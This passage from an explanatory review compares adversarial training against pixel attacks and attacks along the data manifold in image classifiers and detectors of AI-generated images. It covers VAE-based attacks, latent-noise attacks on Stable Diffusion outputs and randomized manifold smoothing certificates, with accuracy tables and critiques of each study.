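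They trained networks against pixel attacks with a budget of 4/255, against attacks on the latent code with a budget of 0.02, or against both. For training on both, they added the two worst-case losses together. The table gives the accuracy of each network:

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Attack on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
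| Against one-step attacks on the code | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Against five-step attacks on the code | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Against both kinds | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against attacks on the code improved both ordinary accuracy and on-manifold robustness, as Stutz and colleagues would expect. But the two didn't always improve together. Five-step training gave more on-manifold robustness but less ordinary accuracy than one-step training. Training against pixel attacks slightly lowered ordinary accuracy but made the network somewhat more robust on the manifold.

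Protection against one kind of attack carried over poorly to the other. Networks trained only against attacks on the latent code had almost no resistance to pixel attacks. Training against both kept nearly all the pixel robustness and also helped against attacks not used in training. Under simulated fog, for example, accuracy was 31.78%, compared with 19.76% for training against pixel attacks alone.

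The labels in this experiment are approximate, even though the manifold is exact. Each generated image inherits the label of the photograph it replaced, and only the small latent budget keeps an altered image in its class, so some of the predictions counted as errors in the last column could be correct. The gains in ordinary accuracy don't depend on how those predictions are scored, and they carried over to the original photographs, where one-step training reached 79.15%, compared with 67.21% for ordinary training on the generated images.

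### Large changes in robustness with little change in test error

Xiao and colleagues found a much sharper separation on MNIST. They trained a network on attacks made with their conditional VAE:

| MNIST network | No attack | Pixel attack | Attack on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| Trained against attacks on the code | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |

On-manifold accuracy rose by 86 percentage points while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.19. If both figures measured the same property, that could hardly happen.

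However, the network may have become robust to this VAE's output and not to unusual handwriting in general. It scored 99.66% against a weaker, one-step attack on the code, better than on real digits. The decoder receives the correct label as an input, so its digits may be unusually clear examples of their class, or contain traces of the label that the network learned to recognise.

With weaker generators, the same training reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 91.80% to 78.93%, while accuracy under the attack on the code rose from 3.41% to 26.66%. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy fell from 67.26% to 45.21%. The networks were partly learning to classify the VAE's blurred pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that the VAE wasn't good enough for CIFAR-100 either. The ImageNet figures in their paper come from Lin and colleagues, so they don't count as a second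 confirmation.

The paper's other construction, which restricts changes to the leading eigenvectors of a class, did better. Training with the first 100 eigenvectors gave 96.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper lists 92.14% for ordinary training and 95.71% for training against pixel attacks. These two numbers look swapped, since training against attacks normally lowers accuracy. If they are, the gain over ordinary training was about half a percentage point. There was no gain on CIFAR-100.

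Xiao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why training against pixel attacks gives so little protection on the manifold. They model the data with a normal distribution and use an input's negative log density as the loss. Moving an input from the mean by a distance t, in a direction where the data have standard deviation s, raises this loss by t²/(2s²). For a move of 0.1, the increase is 0.005 if s is 1, and 50 if s is 0.01. An attacker who can change the pixels only by a fixed amount will therefore move the input in directions where the data hardly vary, and these lead off the manifold. Training against such attacks prepares the model for changes in those directions but not for changes along the manifold.

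The calculation explains where the attacker moves, but this loss measures how unusual an input is, not whether a classifier mislabels it. An ordinary "5" that a network misclassifies as a "6" would have a low loss in the model.

### A test in which the label is certain

Stronger generators have made one cleaner test possible. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated. They kept the text prompt and the image generator, Stable Diffusion, fixed and adjusted only the random noise from which the generator starts. The correct label for every resulting image is "generated", so no human has to check the label.

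They attacked an ordinarily trained detector and two versions of it that they had trained further on successful attacks. For one version, they retrained only the final layer. For the other, they used LoRA, which adjusts a network through small added matrices.

| Detector | Accuracy on images from the generator used in training | Average accuracy over eight generators | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
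| Ordinary training | 95.89% | 79.20% | 75% |
| Final layer retrained on attacks | 95.33% | 84.07% | 57% |
| LoRA, trained on attacks | 97.52% | 94.63% | 25% |

The second detector had slightly higher error than the first on the original generator, but the attack was much less successful against it. Ordinary test error therefore doesn't explain the difference in robustness. Accuracy across generators tracks that difference more closely, but it measures generalization to new distributions, whereas Stutz and colleagues' argument is about new data from the same distribution.

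The comparison covers only three detectors and 100 prompts, and both of the more robust detectors had trained on this attack. For another kind of detector, the two forms of generalization moved in opposite directions. After the same treatment, its accuracy on the original generator fell from 99.30% to 84.11%, while its average accuracy over the eight generators rose from 70.18% to 74.13%.

The images may also be atypical, even though their labels are certain. The attack's loss includes no penalty for unlikely noise, so the search may end at noise that random sampling would almost never produce. The generator can make an image from that noise, but a test set of ordinary samples would be very unlikely to contain such an image.

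### Guarantees along the manifold

A failed attack leaves open whether a mistake was nearby. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, instead aim to rule out changed predictions throughout a region. Schiele, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on on-manifold examples, is also a co-author of this one. Their method has four steps:

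1. Find the 500 training images nearest to the input x.
2. Compute the directions in which these images vary and how much they vary along each.
3. Add random noise with the same shape, scaled by a factor σ, and let the classifier label many noisy copies of x.
4. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, certify that the vote stays the same within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), measured in local standard deviations.

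With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.64. The region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where similar images differ most.

At σ = 0.5, the method certified correct answers about whether the person was smiling for 92 of 100 CelebA faces, compared with 45 for standard smoothing, which adds equal noise in every direction. These figures are not for regions of equal size, because the method multiplies the local variation by σ, while standard smoothing uses σ to set the noise on each pixel directly. The guarantee also applies to noise fixed at the values computed for x, so a system that recomputed the noise for an altered face might give a different answer.

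The method chooses neighbours by pixel distance without using their labels, so the neighbours can include both smiling and unsmiling people. The certified ellipsoid may then extend in a direction that removes the smile. If it extends far enough, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will still output "smiling" for a face that is no longer smiling.
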